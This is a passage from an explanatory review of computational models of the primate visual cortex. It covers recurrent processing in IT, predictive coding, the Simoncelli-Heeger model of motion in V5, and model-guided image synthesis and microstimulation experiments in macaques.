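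Changes in the neural response over time carry information. Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Dynamic Computations in the Primate Ventral Visual Stream*, review recordings in which the early response of IT neurons distinguished faces from other things and the later response distinguished one face from another. To measure how much information is lost by averaging over time, Anthes, Thorat and colleagues (2026), in *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass*, recorded from V1, V4 and IT while two macaques looked at 1,000 photographs. A simple classifier given the average IT activity from 70 to 170 milliseconds categorised 24.6 per cent of the photographs correctly. A small network given the activity in twenty successive steps of 10 milliseconds reached 42.5 per cent. The same network reached only 25.4 per cent when given the average, so its greater flexibility does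 not explain the gain. Shuffling the order of the steps lowered its accuracy from 42.5 to 30 per cent.

Anthes and colleagues also looked for moments when V4 activity improved predictions of IT activity beyond what IT's own recent activity allowed. They found that V4 activity at 46 milliseconds helped to predict IT activity at 74, and that V4 activity at about 80 helped to predict IT activity at about 120. The earlier predictions resembled the early layers of a recognition network, and the later ones resembled its later layers. Even the period that researchers usually treat as a single forward wave therefore seems to contain at least two phases. However, the method shows only that one area's activity predicts another's, and a third area might be driving both.

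*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) combined EEG recordings from 31 volunteers with brain scans of 27. Recurrence, meaning signals that travel backwards or sideways, affected early visual cortex first and then an object-selective region further along. In that region, activity shifted from representing moderately complex features to representing more complex ones.

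### A recurrent layer in three steps

In a recurrent network, a unit's activity depends on the current input and on what the network was doing a moment earlier. Suppose the ball has come to rest behind a fence. Unit A responds to a visible part of its rim, and unit B responds to the next part, which a fence post mostly hides. The picture gives A an input of 1 and B an input of 0.2, and neither input changes. Each unit also receives half of the other's previous activity:

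A(*t*) = 1 + 0.5 × B(*t* − 1)

B(*t*) = 0.2 + 0.5 × A(*t* − 1)

Both units start at 0.

| Step | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.00 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 1.10 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 0.70 |
| 3 | 1 + 0.5 × 0.70 = 1.35 | 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.10 = 0.75 |

The first step gives the same result as a feedforward layer, in which B barely responds. By the second step, B's activity has more than tripled because A is responding to an edge that probably continues behind the post. If the calculation continued, A and B would settle near 1.47 and 0.93. Real models have thousands of units, learn their connection strengths from examples and usually set negative values to zero. Feedback from a higher layer enters the sum in the same way as the sideways signal here.

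### Pictures that monkeys recognise and AlexNet does not

If the cortex needs recurrence to recognise some objects, animals should do better than feedforward networks on certain pictures, and IT should take longer to distinguish the objects in them. Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*, tested both predictions. They used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, some partly hidden, deformed or set against cluttered backgrounds. Each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the viewer then chose between two objects. Two macaques and 88 people did the task, as did AlexNet, an eight-layer feedforward network.

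The researchers measured performance by d′, a score on which 0 means guessing. They picked 266 "challenge" images, on which the monkeys beat AlexNet by at least 1.5, and 149 "control" images, on which the monkeys and AlexNet differed by no more than 0.4. They could not find any single property by eye that separated the two groups of images.

They then recorded from 424 sites in the monkeys' IT. They trained simple classifiers to identify the object from the activity in each 10-millisecond window, and noted when the classifiers first matched the monkeys' accuracy. The median time was 115 milliseconds for control images and 145 for challenge images. IT reached the monkeys' accuracy for about 91 per cent of the challenge images, so the object in most of them could still be identified from IT activity, but later than in control images.

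IT neurons began responding to both groups of images at practically the same moment, which suggests that the 30-millisecond delay wasn't simply due to something like fainter pictures taking longer to reach IT. A delay of about 24 milliseconds remained after the researchers equalised contrast and similar properties. The delay also appeared when the monkeys merely watched the pictures, and in recordings from two animals that had never learned the task, so the extra processing seems to be automatic. Some theories of consciousness give recurrence a central role, but these experiments measured only recognition and the activity that supports it.

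AlexNet's upper layer predicted 44.3 per cent of the explainable variance in IT between 90 and 110 milliseconds, but less than 20 per cent later on, when the answers to many challenge images emerged. The score allows for noise, so noisier late responses do not explain the drop. CORnet, a recurrent network with four layers named after V1, V2, V4 and IT, predicted the late responses better. Its first passes over a picture best matched the early part of the IT response, and its later passes best matched the later part. This is stronger evidence than a higher overall score, because the model's steps occur in the same order as the changes in the cortex. But feedforward networks with more than 20 layers also predicted the late responses about six percentage points better than AlexNet and similar networks did.

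Kar and colleagues also showed the monkeys a scrambled pattern immediately after each picture. Many researchers think such a pattern interrupts recurrent processing but spares the first wave of activity. The pattern impaired recognition more for challenge images than for control images when the picture lasted 167 milliseconds or less. The difference disappeared at 267 milliseconds, as expected if recurrent processing had finished by then.

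These results don't show where the recurrence happens. Signals take roughly 10 to 15 milliseconds to pass from one stage to the next, so 30 milliseconds leaves time for at least two more stages. The signals could travel from IT back to V4 and forward again, through the prefrontal cortex at the front of the brain, or within IT. A slow forward route would also cause a delay. Kar and James DiCarlo later found more direct evidence, described in the review by Dunnhofer, Wehrheim and colleagues. They used a drug to silence part of the prefrontal cortex that sends signals to IT. The early IT response stayed much the same, but the late response weakened, and the classifiers lost accuracy mainly on the images that IT normally solves late. So at least some of the late response depends on feedback from outside the visual areas, which a model of the extrastriate cortex alone would lack.

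### Feedback as a prediction

In the fence example, the returning signal adds to a unit's activity. In predictive coding, which Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard applied to the visual cortex in 1999, each level of the hierarchy instead sends down a prediction of the activity in the level below. The lower level subtracts this prediction from its input and sends up only the error, which the higher level uses to improve its next prediction.

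Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, set out the equations. With a single unit at each of two levels, they reduce to

error = *x* − *w* · *r*

change in *r* = *k* · *w* · error

where *x* is the input, *r* is the activity of the higher unit, *w* is the strength of the connection and *k* sets the speed. Let *x* and *w* be 1 and *k* be 0.5, and let *r* start at 0. The first error is 1, which raises *r* to 0.5. The next error is 0.5, which raises *r* to 0.75, and the one after that is 0.25. The error fades as the prediction improves. Learning uses the same quantities, since *w* changes in proportion to the error multiplied by *r*, both of which are available at the connection itself. Standard training methods need error signals from the far end of the network, and it is unclear how a brain would deliver them.

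The theory therefore predicts two populations of neurons, one holding the current estimate and one signalling the error. Responses that fade when a stimulus is expected fit this prediction, and *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* reports that changes in ventral stream responses over time are consistent with error signals passing through a hierarchy. Fading is weak evidence on its own, because neurons also respond less to a lasting stimulus for simpler reasons, such as fatigue.

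A model that only predicts its input from higher layers tends to be poor at naming objects. The version by Oliviers and colleagues predicts in both directions. A fast forward sweep gives every layer a starting value, and the layers then adjust to minimize the prediction errors in both directions. On small pictures of digits and clothes, it classified about as accurately as a model built only for classifying, and it produced typical pictures of each class about as well as a model built for that. This sequence at least broadly resembles an IT response, though the researchers did not compare the model with neurons.

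Until recently, predictive-coding networks also matched the brain poorly. Gütlin, Auksztulewicz and Doerig (2026), in *Local learning is all you need*, trained a new family of these networks on video and compared them with brain scans of people looking at 515 photographs. Their main version did significantly better than two leading feedforward networks in 7 of 14 comparisons across seven visual regions, and significantly worse in none. This version learns from prediction errors but does not subtract the prediction from the signal it passes on. When the researchers added the subtraction, as in the classic theory, the match held up in early visual cortex but dropped sharply in higher areas. The feedforward networks then did better in 21 of 28 comparisons.

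These results support learning by prediction more than they support the idea that the forward signal is an error. However, they do not show that the brain learns by prediction, because versions of the network with standard training matched the scans well too. The scans are also too slow to test the order of events within a single response.

### How well the models reproduce the timing

Adding recurrent connections to a network does not ensure that its activity will change as the cortex's does. Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, recorded from 131 IT sites while two monkeys watched 300-millisecond videos. Feedforward networks that processed the video frame by frame predicted the early responses fairly well but did much worse between about 480 and 570 milliseconds. Recurrent networks were no better. Networks trained on video, for tasks such as recognising actions,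 did modestly better in the late period.

The researchers then removed the objects' appearance by replacing each object with random dots that moved as the object had, so that a ball rolling right became a patch of noise drifting right. Classifiers trained to read the direction of movement from IT during ordinary videos still worked on the dot videos. The same kind of classifier, applied to the networks' units, performed at chance for every type of network. The video networks had apparently tracked changes in how an object looked, whereas IT also carries information about motion that does not depend on appearance. This goes beyond the usual description of the ventral stream as a pathway for identifying things. Some of the motion information may come from V5, which connects with V4.

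The recurrent models' failure here seems to conflict with CORnet's success in 2019. But that study used still pictures and measured responses only up to about a quarter of a second. Most recurrent models also run for only a few steps, so they may capture the first round or two of feedback and nothing later.

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino (2025), in *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, tested 15 networks and 218 people on pictures that were cluttered, scrambled or partly hidden. Patterns meant to interrupt visual processing made people worse at the hard pictures but not the easy ones, which suggests that recognising the hard ones relied on recurrence. Yet recurrent networks had no significant advantage over feedforward ones once the researchers allowed for the number of adjustable connections. The most accurate network was VGG16, a large feedforward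 one. Among the recurrent networks, the larger ones were worse at reproducing which objects people mistook for which. With only 15 networks, the study could have missed a small benefit of recurrence, but its results do not support the view that adding recurrence makes a model's behaviour more human.

### Rewriting a recurrent network as a feedforward one

Large feedforward networks can do as well as recurrent ones because a recurrent network can be rewritten mathematically as a larger feedforward one. If we make three copies of the pair of units from the fence example, we can give the first copy the picture, the second the picture and the first copy's output, and the third the picture and the second copy's output. Every connection then runs forward, and the third copy produces 1.35 and 0.75, as before. This procedure is called unrolling, and van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) explain in *Going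 in circles is the way forward* that it works for any recurrent network that runs for a limited number of steps.

Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex*, applied the idea to residual networks, in which each layer adds its result to what it received:

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *K*(*h*ₜ₋₁)

Here *h* is the activity and *K* is the operation a layer performs. If *K* is the same in every layer, a network of a hundred layers is equivalent to one layer run a hundred times. Engineers had built residual networks with as many as 1,202 layers, while the ventral stream has about half a dozen areas. Liao and Poggio suggested that the very deep networks work well because they approximate a shallow system with loops. In their tests on small photographs, forcing the layers to share connection strengths reduced accuracy only slightly.

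Both CORnet and the deeper feedforward networks predicted the late IT responses better than AlexNet did. The better fit shows that IT's later activity reflects additional steps of processing, but it doesn't show whether loops supply those steps. The evidence for loops comes from the anatomy and from experiments such as silencing the prefrontal cortex.

Recurrence still has advantages despite this equivalence. van Bergen and Kriegeskorte point out that unrolling multiplies the number of units and connections, so the feedforward equivalent of a brain circuit might be too big to fit in a skull. A feedforward network also takes the same number of steps for every picture, while a recurrent one can stop early when the picture is easy. Butkus, Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, explored both points by training over a thousand recurrent networks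 with penalties for using many units per layer, many layers or many steps. Networks with less of one could reach about the same accuracy by using more of another. When the number of steps could vary between pictures, the networks took more steps if part of a picture was covered, although there were no covered pictures in their training. The time they took also partly tracked how long people needed for the same pictures, even after allowing for difficulty.

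The mathematics of unrolling, on which some theorists have based an argument about consciousness, concerns only what the two networks compute. Their physical organisation differs, so damage affects them differently. If unit B fails in the recurrent network, A stays at 1 however long the network runs. If only the first copy of B fails in the unrolled network, the second copy still reaches 0.70, and the third copy of A still reaches 1.35.

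## Models of motion in area V5

The networks in the last two sections mostly imitate the ventral stream, and researchers had to train them because nobody could write a formula for an IT neuron. Models of V5 began with a formula. *Area V5* (Zeki, 2015) explains that most V5 neurons fire for movement in a particular direction and at a particular speed, whatever the colour, so they would respond to a green ball rolling right just as they do to a red one. Damage around this area left one patient unable to see most movement, so a model of V5 describes a part of sight that a person can lose on its own.

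### Two gratings and a plaid

V1 neurons that respond to different parts of the rolling ball's rim signal different directions because each registers only movement at right angles to the piece of rim in its small window of the visual field. Researchers study this problem with gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes. When a grating slides along its own stripes, the image in a neuron's window doesn't change.

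Suppose one grating drifts up and to the right, 45 degrees above rightward, at 1 degree of visual angle per second. A second drifts 45 degrees below rightward at the same speed. Laid over each other, they form a plaid. If the plaid is a single object moving at speed *v*ₓ to the right and *v*ᵧ upwards, each grating allows only certain combinations:

0.71 × *v*ₓ + 0.71 × *v*ᵧ = 1

0.71 × *v*ₓ − 0.71 × *v*ᵧ = 1

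Each equation alone has infinitely many solutions, but the two share only one, in which *v*ᵧ is 0 and *v*ₓ is about 1.41. The plaid therefore moves right at about 1.41 degrees per second. Researchers call this method the intersection of constraints because each equation is a line on a graph of possible velocities, and the solution is where the lines cross. Averaging the two gratings' velocities would give the right direction here but only half the speed.

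Plaids can reveal whether a neuron signals the motion of the component gratings or of the whole pattern. Suppose a neuron fires most when a single grating drifts right. If it signals the components, a plaid moving right hardly excites it, because neither of the plaid's two gratings drifts right. It fires more when the plaid moves 45 degrees above or below rightward, because one of the gratings then drifts right. If it signals the whole pattern, it fires most when the plaid itself moves right. *A Model of Neuronal Responses in Visual Area MT* (Simoncelli and Heeger, 1998) describes recordings by J. A. Movshon and colleagues in which every V1 neuron signalled the components. In V5, about a third did so, and another third signalled the whole pattern.

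### From V1 to V5 in four steps

Simoncelli and Heeger built a model that turns component signals into pattern signals. Its input is a black-and-white film seen by one eye. For each point and moment, the model calculates the contrast, which is the brightness there minus the average brightness, divided by that average.

In the first step, each model V1 cell computes a sum of recent contrasts in a small region, using positive and negative weights. Delays make the cell selective for direction. If signals from the left of the region are delayed more than signals from the right, the two arrive together when an edge moves right but at different times when it moves left. The model has 28 such filters at every location, each of which responds most strongly to a different combination of tilt and movement. It sets negative sums to zero, because firing rates cannot be negative, and squares the rest.

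The second step divides each cell's result by the pooled activity of its neighbours:

response = *K* × *L*² / (sum of all *L*² + σ²)

*L* is the cell's weighted sum, *K* sets the maximum response, and σ keeps the response small when the contrast is very low. If *K* and σ are 1, a cell's *L*² is 4 and the pool's total is 16, the response is 4/17, or 0.24. Doubling the contrast quadruples both figures, and the response becomes 16/65, or 0.25. The response therefore depends on the kind of movement and is largely unaffected by the stripes' contrast. The model then averages neighbouring cells with the same preferences, which removes the effect of a stripe's exact position. The result is called motion energy, the strength of movement in one direction at one place.

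In the third step, each V5 neuron takes a weighted sum of these V1 outputs. The geometry of the plaid determines the weights. Consider a V5 neuron that prefers rightward motion at 1.41 degrees per second. When an object moves that way, an edge whose own direction is θ degrees away from rightward passes a small window at

1.41 × cos θ degrees per second.

This gives 1.41 at 0 degrees, 1 at 45 degrees and 0.71 at 60 degrees. V1 cells that prefer these combinations of direction and speed get positive weights, and cells that prefer very different combinations get negative ones. The plaid excites two groups of V1 cells with positive weights, which prefer directions on either side of rightward, so the V5 neuron responds strongly. Either grating alone excites only one of these groups. The fourth step repeats the squaring and the division among V5 neurons.

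A single V5 neuron's response depends on contrast and pattern as well as velocity, so velocity has to be identified from the activity of the whole population. If we arrange the model neurons on a map by preferred velocity, a single grating produces a ridge of activity along all the velocities consistent with its motion. A plaid produces two ridges with a peak where they cross, and two sheets of dots sliding through each other produce two peaks.

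### What the model explains and what it misses

Simoncelli and Heeger adjusted six constants by hand and kept them the same for nearly all their simulations. The model reproduced the responses of component and pattern neurons to gratings and plaids, and three kinds of speed preference. It also matched recordings made with moving dots. A neuron's firing rose almost in a straight line as more dots moved together in its preferred direction, and fell as more moved together in the opposite direction. Adding dots that moved in a non-preferred direction suppressed the response, as it does in real neurons. These comparisons mostly concern the shapes of curves from single example neurons, which is a looser test than predicting the responses of many neurons to new films.

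Recent anatomical evidence supports the idea of two steps but suggests that more of the computation happens in V5. Trepka, Yue and colleagues recorded from many neurons at once in macaque V5 (*A modular neural circuit for computing the motion of objects*, 2026). They found that component and pattern neurons are distinct cell types in separate modules, and that pattern neurons combine signals from a range of component neurons. Simoncelli and Heeger had connected their model's pattern neurons directly to V1, but they mentioned component neurons within V5 as a possible intermediate stage.

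The model fails on second-order motion, in which something other than brightness moves. For example, the region of strongest flicker might drift right across a screen of flickering dots. People see the drift, but the brightness has no more energy moving right than left, so the model's V1 stage can't detect the direction. It is unclear how much V5 contributes to seeing this kind of motion, because many V5 neurons responded to its direction in one set of recordings but very few did in another.

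The model also wrongly predicts when people will see a plaid as two gratings sliding over each other instead of one pattern. This depends on the brightness of the places where the stripes cross. The model predicts that the gratings separate most easily when the brightness at the crossings is the sum of the two gratings' brightnesses. But people saw that plaid as one pattern, and saw separate gratings when the brightnesses were multiplied. The responses of V5 neurons in monkeys changed in step with what people reported, and the neurons behaved more like component neurons for the multiplied plaid. Simoncelli and Heeger thought that compressing the brightness values at the start of the model would shift the prediction in the right direction.

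The model also produces only steady firing rates and leaves out depth, the influence of movement outside the receptive field, and every input except V1. Zeki notes that V5 neurons prefer speeds of about 30 degrees per second on average, while direction-selective cells in V1 prefer speeds below 16. Signals from V2 and V3, or from the routes that bypass V1, may explain some of the difference. The model also lacks feedback from higher areas. When a person walks or turns their eyes, the whole image moves across the retina, and *Flexible computation of object motion and depth based on viewing geometry* suggests that higher areas send V5 information about this movement.

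### Learning from one's own movement

The image movement caused by walking and turning could also explain why V5 has the neurons it does. In *Your head is there to move you around*, Mineault, Bakhtiari and colleagues (2021) tested whether a network trained only to estimate its own movement would develop units similar to those neurons. They trained DorsalNet, whose filters extend over time as well as space, on almost 40,000 short films from a camera moving through simulated environments. The network had to estimate the camera's heading, speed and rotation from ten frames.

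DorsalNet learned motion features like those of V1, V5 and MST. Networks trained to recognise human actions did not, although their training videos also contained many moving objects. Across networks and layers, more accurate estimates of heading went with better predictions of V5 (correlation 0.66). Yamins and colleagues found a similar link between recognising objects and predicting IT. A network trained on images centred on a walking person's gaze also developed preferences like those in V5 and MST, according to *A deep learning model of self-motion using gaze-centered image sequences*.

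DorsalNet leaves much of the activity unexplained. With ridge regression, its normalised correlations were 0.25 and 0.38 on two sets of V5 recordings and 0.45 on recordings from MST. Squaring these correlations gives between 6 and 21 per cent of the variance. An older network trained only to judge which way patches of photographs were moving scored 0.24 and 0.33 on the same V5 recordings, so most of the match does not require learning about self-motion. DorsalNet's lead was larger with other fitting methods.

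Layton and Steinmetz (2024) challenge the explanation more directly in *Accuracy optimized neural networks do not effectively model optic flow tuning*. They studied MSTd, the part of MST that responds to the flow of the whole image as an animal moves. Their networks estimated self-motion accurately, but the units' preferences for different kinds of flow did not match those of MSTd neurons well. In later tests on 54 networks, accuracy at the task did not predict how well the units matched the neurons, and networks trained to reconstruct V5-like signals matched them most closely.

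Mineault and colleagues and Layton and Steinmetz may disagree partly because they measure different things. Mineault and colleagues let a regression combine many units to predict each neuron, while Layton and Steinmetz compared the tuning of units and neurons. A weighted sum of units can predict a neuron's responses even if no single unit resembles that neuron. Layton and Steinmetz's objection applies more to MSTd than to V5, but it still makes self-motion a less secure explanation of the dorsal stream than it seemed in 2021. Few researchers have recorded dorsal neurons during natural films, and *STSBench* now provides a large set of recordings for testing such models.

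### Models that share people's mistakes

Modellers can also compare a network's output with what people report seeing. Accuracy alone is a poor measure of this similarity, because a program that measures motion perfectly will agree with people whenever they are right. *Machine Learning Modeling for Multi-order Human Visual Motion Processing* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a partial correlation, which removes the agreement that comes from both being correct. The remaining correlation measures whether the model makes the same errors as people.

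Their model keeps much of the 1998 design. Its first stage has 256 motion-energy units whose responses are divided by pooled activity, but training sets each unit's preferred direction and speed. The second stage, which represents V5, links all places in the image that have similar motion and combines their signals over repeated steps. Component-type units turned out to be more common in the first stage and pattern-type units in the second, as in V1 and V5.

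The model's partial correlation with people's judgments of motion in film clips was 0.52. FFV1MT, another model of the path from V1 to V5, reached 0.31, and DorsalNet, with an output layer added for the comparison, reached 0.17. RAFT, an engineering program that matches points between frames, reached 0.20, even though its correlation with the true motion was 0.98. When RAFT's architecture was trained on Sun and colleagues' own films, it reached 0.43, so the choice of training films accounts for a good part of the model's lead.

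Sun and colleagues then added a second channel to detect second-order motion, in which five trainable layers process the film before the motion-energy filters. The channel did not help when the network learned from ordinary motion data, but it worked once the training included glossy, transparent and metallic objects. Reflections slide across the surface of a shiny ball as it rolls, so following the brightness is misleading. With this training, the model's average correlation with human judgements of second-order motion was 0.90, compared with 0.10 for RAFT. Animals may therefore have evolved the ability to see second-order motion because it helps them follow shiny or wet objects, although the experiment shows only that training with such objects is enough for this network to learn it.

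A harder test is the Rotating Snakes illusion, a still picture in which rings of repeating light and dark elements seem to turn, especially just after a small eye movement. In *Do vision models perceive illusory motion in static images like humans?*, Rosario, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed it to ten models and shifted the image to imitate eye movements. They scored each output from −1 (rotation opposite to what people see) to 1 (a perfect match). Nine of the models detected real rotation, but most scored near zero on the illusion. FFV1MT produced almost no motion, and DorsalNet produced irregular noise.

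Only the two-channel model of Sun and colleagues reproduced the illusion even partly, and the rotation it produced was patchy. It worked for grey and blue-yellow versions, but the rotation was often in the wrong direction for red-green ones, although people see all the versions turn the same way. Sun also co-wrote the comparison, though the team checked the result against separate data from human observers. None of the models simulates peripheral vision, where the illusion is strongest. The test is useful for the study of consciousness because the experience differs from the stimulus, so a model cannot succeed just by measuring the image correctly. It bears only on specific consciousness, in this case which motion people see.

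### Written equations and trained weights

Simoncelli and Heeger's equations are useful mainly because readers can work out new predictions from them. By the cosine rule, the V5 neuron that prefers rightward motion at 1.41 degrees per second should respond to a grating drifting at half that speed most strongly when the grating moves 60 degrees above or below rightward, and less when it moves straight right. An earlier study of 13 neurons found no such double peak, but it used moving bars. In preliminary recordings with gratings, some pattern neurons clearly had one. The equations also show why the model cannot detect second-order motion and where to add the missing step.

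Training can help explain what such neurons are good for, which the equations do not address. It also produces models that can handle natural films. However, researchers then have to find out how the trained model works, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that theirs is less transparent than traditional models. Rosario and colleagues investigated this by retraining the model without one channel or the other. Either change greatly weakened the illusion but left the model's response to real rotation intact. This suggests that most existing explanations of the illusion, which rely on brightness signals alone, may be incomplete.

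Researchers can also examine a trained model by finding images that excite it. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) took a model that predicts brain responses and adjusted still images step by step to raise the predicted activity of V5. The resulting images looked like frozen motion, with streaks and converging lines. The paper suggests that the model learned from video to detect signs of movement in still pictures, but acknowledges that still images cannot show whether it also responds to real motion. A simpler explanation of why streaks might raise the predicted activity comes from the 1998 equations. At 90 degrees the cosine is zero, so an edge parallel to an object's path does not appear to move. A pattern neuron that prefers rightward motion should therefore respond somewhat to a stationary horizontal bar, and many real ones do.

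## Using models to drive neurons and change what is seen

Researchers can use a network such as TRIBE v2 to compute an image that should excite V5, but they have to show the image to a person or an animal and record the response to find out whether it does. This is a stricter test than predicting responses to ordinary photographs. Bowers and colleagues objected that with ordinary photographs, a model that relies on texture can match a neuron that responds to shape. An image computed to excite such a model might be full of fur and have no outline, and the neuron would barely respond to it.

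Differently wired circuits can respond most strongly to the same image, so an image that succeeds in driving a neuron doesn't show how the neuron produces its response. An experiment may change how neurons fire, what an animal chooses or what a person reports seeing, and a change in one does not guarantee a change in the others.

### Images computed for V4

To train a network, a computer adjusts the connection weights and leaves the images alone. To find an image that excites a chosen unit or neuron, it does the reverse. The weights stay fixed, and the computer works out for every pixel how much a small increase in brightness would raise or lower the predicted response *ŷ*. It then changes each pixel's brightness *p* accordingly:

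new *p* = old *p* + *s* × (change in *ŷ* per unit change in *p*)

Here *s* sets the step size. Suppose *s* is 0.1 and two pixels each have a brightness of 0.5. Brightening the first pixel raises the prediction at a rate of 2, so the pixel's new brightness is 0.7. Brightening the second lowers the prediction at a rate of 1, so that pixel's new brightness is 0.4. After many repetitions, the image contains whatever the model responds to most.

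In *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019) used a network model to compute images for chosen recording sites in monkey V4, then showed the images to the animals. The images pushed the targeted sites beyond the levels of activity that occur naturally. Photographs do not produce such high activity at these sites, so they could not have shown that the model was right about this range.

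The researchers also tried to control many sites independently, which is harder. When two sites have receptive fields in different parts of the scene, an image can excite one and leave the other's field blank. But many of the V4 sites had overlapping fields, so the same patch of the image had to excite one site but not another. Bashivan and colleagues achieved more independent control than anyone had before, though they described the method as "not yet perfect". They expected more accurate models to give more accurate control.

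### Models fitted directly to V4

Training a model directly on neural responses can make it more accurate. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, using data from 44 recording sessions with three monkeys. Each session covered about 50 V4 neurons and 2,000 images. They fed the activity of a middle layer of an object-recognition network into a group of smaller networks, which they trained to predict V4 responses. The combined model explained about 60 per cent of the explainable variance in new recordings, compared with 45 per cent for the best recognition network with an ordinary linear fit.

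This model had 60 million adjustable numbers, which made it almost as hard to understand as the cortex. The researchers therefore used it to predict each neuron's responses to 12 million photographs and trained a much smaller network on those predictions. They then removed the filters that contributed least. The resulting model of a single neuron typically had about 150 filters instead of 150,000, and still explained 55 per cent of the variance. It was small enough for them to trace how one model neuron detects dots and propose a circuit that real dot-selective neurons might use. The published version, *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex* (2026), reports that models of V1 and IT neurons can also be made much smaller.

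Cowley and colleagues tested whether their compact models could control neurons' responses by using models from earlier sessions to choose images for later ones. Images computed from scratch drove the neurons about 2.5 times as strongly as randomly chosen photographs did, and photographs that the models picked from a collection of 500,000 drove them 2.4 times as strongly. The models had predicted that the computed images would produce the largest responses, so they overestimated the effect of images that look unlike photographs.

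A subtler test changed a photograph's pixels by an average of only 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some changes were meant to raise a neuron's response and others to lower it, and both had large effects in the predicted direction. The altered photographs still looked much like the original. A large change in a V4 neuron's firing can therefore occur without an obvious change in what a viewer sees, although the experiment did not test whether the monkeys could tell the pictures apart.

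When an image computed from a model strongly excites a neuron, the result supports the model only because the model specified the image before anyone recorded the response. Researchers can also obtain strong responses without a model. *Seeing Context* (Xiao, 2023) describes a method that shows a monkey a set of generated images, measures how strongly a neuron responds to each, and uses the results to generate the next set. Later images excite the neuron more strongly, even though the computer has no model of it. In IT, many of the resulting images excited neurons strongly without clearly showing any kind of object. In *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, Wang and Ponce also used the responses of neurons in V1, V4 and IT to guide image generation.

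Some recent work tests images on "digital twins", which are networks fitted to recordings and used in place of the animal. In *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), a program took the images that most and least excited each V4 neuron, wrote a short verbal description of what excites the neuron, and generated new images from the description. For 96.1 per cent of neurons, the twin's responses to the images meant to excite the neuron were above the 95th percentile for natural images, compared with about 10 per cent for random images. Real neurons might respond less strongly, since Cowley's models overestimated responses to computed images.

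### A network laid out on a sheet

An electrode can stimulate the extrastriate cortex directly, while an image reaches it only through the eye and earlier visual areas. But the current spreads through a patch of tissue, so its effect depends on which neurons lie next to one another. Neighbouring patches of V4 and IT often respond most strongly to similar stimuli. *Integrative characterization of the topography of V4 neural codes* (2025) studies this layout using a model fitted to images of the surface of V4 in three macaques, with the surface divided into squares 90 micrometres wide.

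To simulate an electrode, researchers need a topographic network, in which every unit has a position on a flat sheet. Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-guided microstimulation steers primate visual behavior*, trained such networks to recognise altered versions of the same picture, without labels. The training also included a penalty for each layer:

penalty = 1 − correlation(*r*, *D*), where *D* = 1/(*d* + 1)

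For each pair of units, *r* is the similarity of their responses and *d* is the distance between them. *D* is 1 for two units in the same place and 0.1 for two units 9 steps apart. The penalty is small if nearby units respond alike and distant units do not. In the trained networks, the edge tilt that units preferred changed smoothly across the early layers, and the last layer contained patches selective for categories such as faces. The visual cortex has both arrangements.

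They then added simulated current, which raises the activity of a unit at distance *d* from the electrode by

Δ*r*(*d*) = min(*r*_base + γ × *f*, *r*_max) × exp(−*d*/λ).

The baseline rate *r*_base is 30 spikes per second, *f* is the number of electrical pulses per second, and γ sets how much each pulse adds. The "min" term caps the increase at *r*_max, 200 spikes per second. The last part makes the effect fade with distance, and a stronger current increases λ, so the effect spreads further. If the pulses are fast enough to reach the maximum and λ is 0.5 millimetres, a unit at the electrode gains 200 spikes per second, a unit half a millimetre away gains 74, and a unit a millimetre away gains 27.

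### From the model to two macaques

Mehrer and colleagues tested the model's predictions on two macaques with grids of electrodes in IT. They first had to match each electrode to a site on the simulated sheet. They recorded activity while the monkeys looked at 4,000 computer-generated images, and selected the networks and electrode grids for which the network best predicted that activity. They then moved a simulated grid over the sheet, trying different positions and angles. At each placement, they correlated the responses of each simulated site with those of the corresponding real site and averaged the correlations over the 64 electrodes. They used the placement with the highest average to match every electrode to a site in the model.

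For each candidate electrode, the researchers generated sequences of seven images. They used an image generator that turned a list of 512 numbers into a picture, and they had worked out how those numbers related to activity in IT. This let them change the picture in steps that should raise or lower activity at one site without changing activity at the other sites. The first and last images in each sequence were the two extremes.

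In each trial the monkey saw one image of the sequence for a fifth of a second. After a brief grey screen, the first and last images of the sequence appeared side by side, and the monkey looked at the one that seemed more similar to the image it had just seen. It received juice for correct answers. The middle image had no correct answer, so the monkey received juice at random on half of those trials, which gave it no reason to favour either side. In half of all trials, a current of 50 microamperes passed through one electrode for 200 milliseconds, starting soon after the trial's first image appeared. If the current acted like a change in the picture, it should have shifted the monkey's choices towards one end of the sequence.

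The network made the same choice by comparing activity in its last layer. It counted as choosing the last image if the activity for the sample image was closer to the activity for the last image than for the first. The researchers ran the test with and without simulated current, then tested the monkeys with the combinations of site and image that had the largest predicted shifts. They measured each shift as the change in the area under a curve showing how often the monkey or the network chose a given end of the series for each of the seven images.

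In the first experiment, combinations with larger predicted shifts tended to produce larger observed ones. The correlation was 0.53 across both monkeys (0.58 in one and 0.53 in the other), so the predictions accounted for about 28 per cent of the variation between combinations. The model also tended to overestimate the size of the shifts. Averaged over all combinations, the monkeys' choices did not shift significantly in the predicted direction. This is compatible with the correlation, which depends only on how the combinations compare with one another and can be high even if half of them shift choices in the wrong direction.

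For the second experiment, the researchers allowed stimulation sites to be 1.2 millimetres apart instead of 1.6, which gave them more sites to choose from. Only the first monkey took part, because the signals from the second monkey's electrodes had deteriorated. This time the first monkey's choices shifted significantly in the predicted direction (p = 0.043). But the correlation between predicted and observed shifts fell to 0.09, which is no evidence that the model could still predict which combinations would have stronger effects.

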